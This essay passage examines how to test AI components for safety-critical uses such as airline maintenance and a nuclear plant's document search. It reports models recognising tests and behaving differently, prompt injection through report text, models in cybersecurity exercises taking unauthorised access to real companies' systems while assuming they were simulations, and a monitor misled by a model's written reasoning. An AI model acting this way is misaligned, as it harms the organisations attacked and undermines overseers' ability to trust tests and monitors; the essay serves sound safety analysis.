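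The other half is the assumptions about the model's inputs. An airspeed reading has a range, but a defect report can contain any text. Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel, so if someone pastes "treat this item as closed" into a report, the model may follow it as if it were the mechanic's instruction. A random sample of past reports is unlikely to include such a sentence.

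Test results also apply only to the version tested, which the supplier may replace. Anthropic put eight of its Claude models through the same simulated cybersecurity exercise, which had no solution within its rules. Claude Opus 4.7 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, in 22 per cent of runs. The figure was 39 per cent for Opus 4.8, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 82 per cent for another model, Mythos 5. These rates are probably higher than in normal use because the program running the exercise tried to provoke harm. But they show that an airline can't assume a newer model is at least as safe as the one it tested.

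### When a component treats tests differently

Statistical testing also assumes that a component responds to a test as it would to a real demand. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption by selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the exhaust controls only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

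A language model can acquire a similar dependence through training, without anyone programming it in. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) point out in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that the term need not imply anything like human awareness.

Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Normally, 4,603 failure-free tests support a failure probability of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence. If the model recognises a share r of them, and its behaviour in those reveals nothing about real use, only (1 − r) × 4,603 tests count. If r is 0.9, about 460 remain, and they support a failure probability of only 0.01. If r is 0.99, the 46 remaining tests support about 0.1. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit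 on the failure probability. Testers rarely know r, so they can't simply run more tests to make up for it.

### Can models tell the difference?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions, to measure how well 12 models could tell them apart. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of three commercial families.

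The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a supplier's actual traffic. Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test also measures what the model can recognise, which may be more than what influences its answers when it isn't asked.

Testers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took records of staff at Britain's AI Security Institute using a coding agent, and reran the same tasks in a simulation that closely imitated the agent's normal surroundings. They then showed models pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked which was simulated. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could still recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because such opportunities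 are rare in ordinary work.

Souly and colleagues argue that these tests can still be representative if the same tasks would make the model equally suspicious in real use. This is a reasonable defence of the statistics, but it is not very reassuring, because a model that takes a rare emergency for an exercise in a test may also do so in a real emergency.

Models may also respond more to the format of a test than to its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 smaller models that anyone can download. The best scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model scored above 0.622 on prompts that separated format from purpose. Even a response to format alone is a problem for an engineer if that format never occurs in service.

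Testers commonly look for recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method can make recognition seem rare even as it becomes more common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent, but unprompted remarks fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

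Donnelly and colleagues then looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal signals. They trained a model to print a special symbol when it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check the accuracy of three kinds of detector. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best detector of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, which is too low to rely on.

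### How much does behaviour change?

Abdelnabi and Salem edited the internal weights of three models to make them reason more or less about being tested. They then measured how often the models carried out harmful requests that named real organisations, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University:

| Model | Unmodified | Less test recognition | More test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
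| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

When Qwen3 was edited to recognise tests less, it carried out twice as many harmful requests, so ordinary tests may make it look safer than it is. The other two models became somewhat safer after the same kind of edit. Qwen3 also complied slightly more often when edited to recognise tests more, so some of the change may be a side effect of the editing.

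Other experiments found smaller effects. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0 per cent of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, but it also fell, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on models' answers.

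Evidence about commercial models is less direct. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to it recognising the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Since the effect of recognising a test differs in size and direction between models, engineers can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

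### A simulation with a live connection

The opposite mistake, treating real systems as a test, has already caused harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

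The exercises relied on a contract between the model and its surroundings, under which the model could safely attack whatever it found as long as the surroundings contained only practice machines. That assumption was false, and the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models often referred to their surroundings as simulated. It then reran parts of the recorded sessions with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped in the original session when it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the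 company was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

Isolating the exercises properly would have prevented the incidents, but the assumption that the models would stop when they encountered real systems was also false. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

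The pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. After an incident with its own models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48 per cent of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

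### Giving the model a smaller job

Engineers can recover some of the missing assumptions by narrowing the model's task. The airline could have its model assign each defect report one of 50 fault codes, and keep the same version in use. Testers could then draw real reports at random and compare the model's codes with those of experienced mechanics. Because these reports would be in their usual format, the model would also have few clues that it was being tested. The nuclear regulators' advice to limit an AI component's outputs serves a similar purpose.

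However, a permitted output can still be wrong. The list of codes doesn't stop the model from giving a cracked bracket the code for cosmetic damage. The airline would have to show that such errors are rare enough, or that a later inspection would catch them. The airline also has to enforce the limits outside the model. In Anthropic's exercises, the model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but the network allowed it.

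### Checking the work with conventional software

A model might propose a flight route, and a conventional program could reject any route that leaves too little fuel, passes too close to the ground or crosses closed airspace. As with a runtime monitor, safety then depends mainly on the checker. If the checker covers every danger, it no longer matters whether the model behaves differently in tests than in use.

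Few tasks allow such a complete check. A program can confirm that a recommended repair cites an existing page of the manual, but a program that decides whether the page applies to the crack being repaired is much harder to write. Developers may then use another language model as the checker, but both models can make the same error.

Anthropic replayed the incidents to one of its monitors, ita language model. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A different automatic check would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's.

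### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the AI Security Institute have drafted templates. One is for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case for a frontier model often amounts to a report that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. That argument is weaker if the model can recognise a test, and Li and colleagues say that any safety case based on recognisable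 tests has to account for this.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic would have had to justify this choice in a safety case that covered development. That might not have changed the decision, since the tests at the time showed only a small difference between the versions.

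A more basic difficulty is that a safety case covers a specific use in a specific environment, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use or environment. Its supplier can provide evidence about the model, but an airline or power plant operator has to make the safety case for its own use.

### A document search at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would install a generative AI system at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California. The system, Neutron Enterprise from the start-up Atomic Canyon, helps staff find information in the plant's technical and regulatory documents. It runs on computers at the site and does not operate the reactor.

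These limits make the hazards much easier to analyse. A bad search result cannot move a valve by itself, and staff can open the listed documents and judge whether they are relevant. They are less likely to notice if the search leaves out a document they needed, such as a warning about the part they are about to repair. The plant could measure how often this happens by testing the search on past questions for which its engineers have found all the relevant documents by hand.
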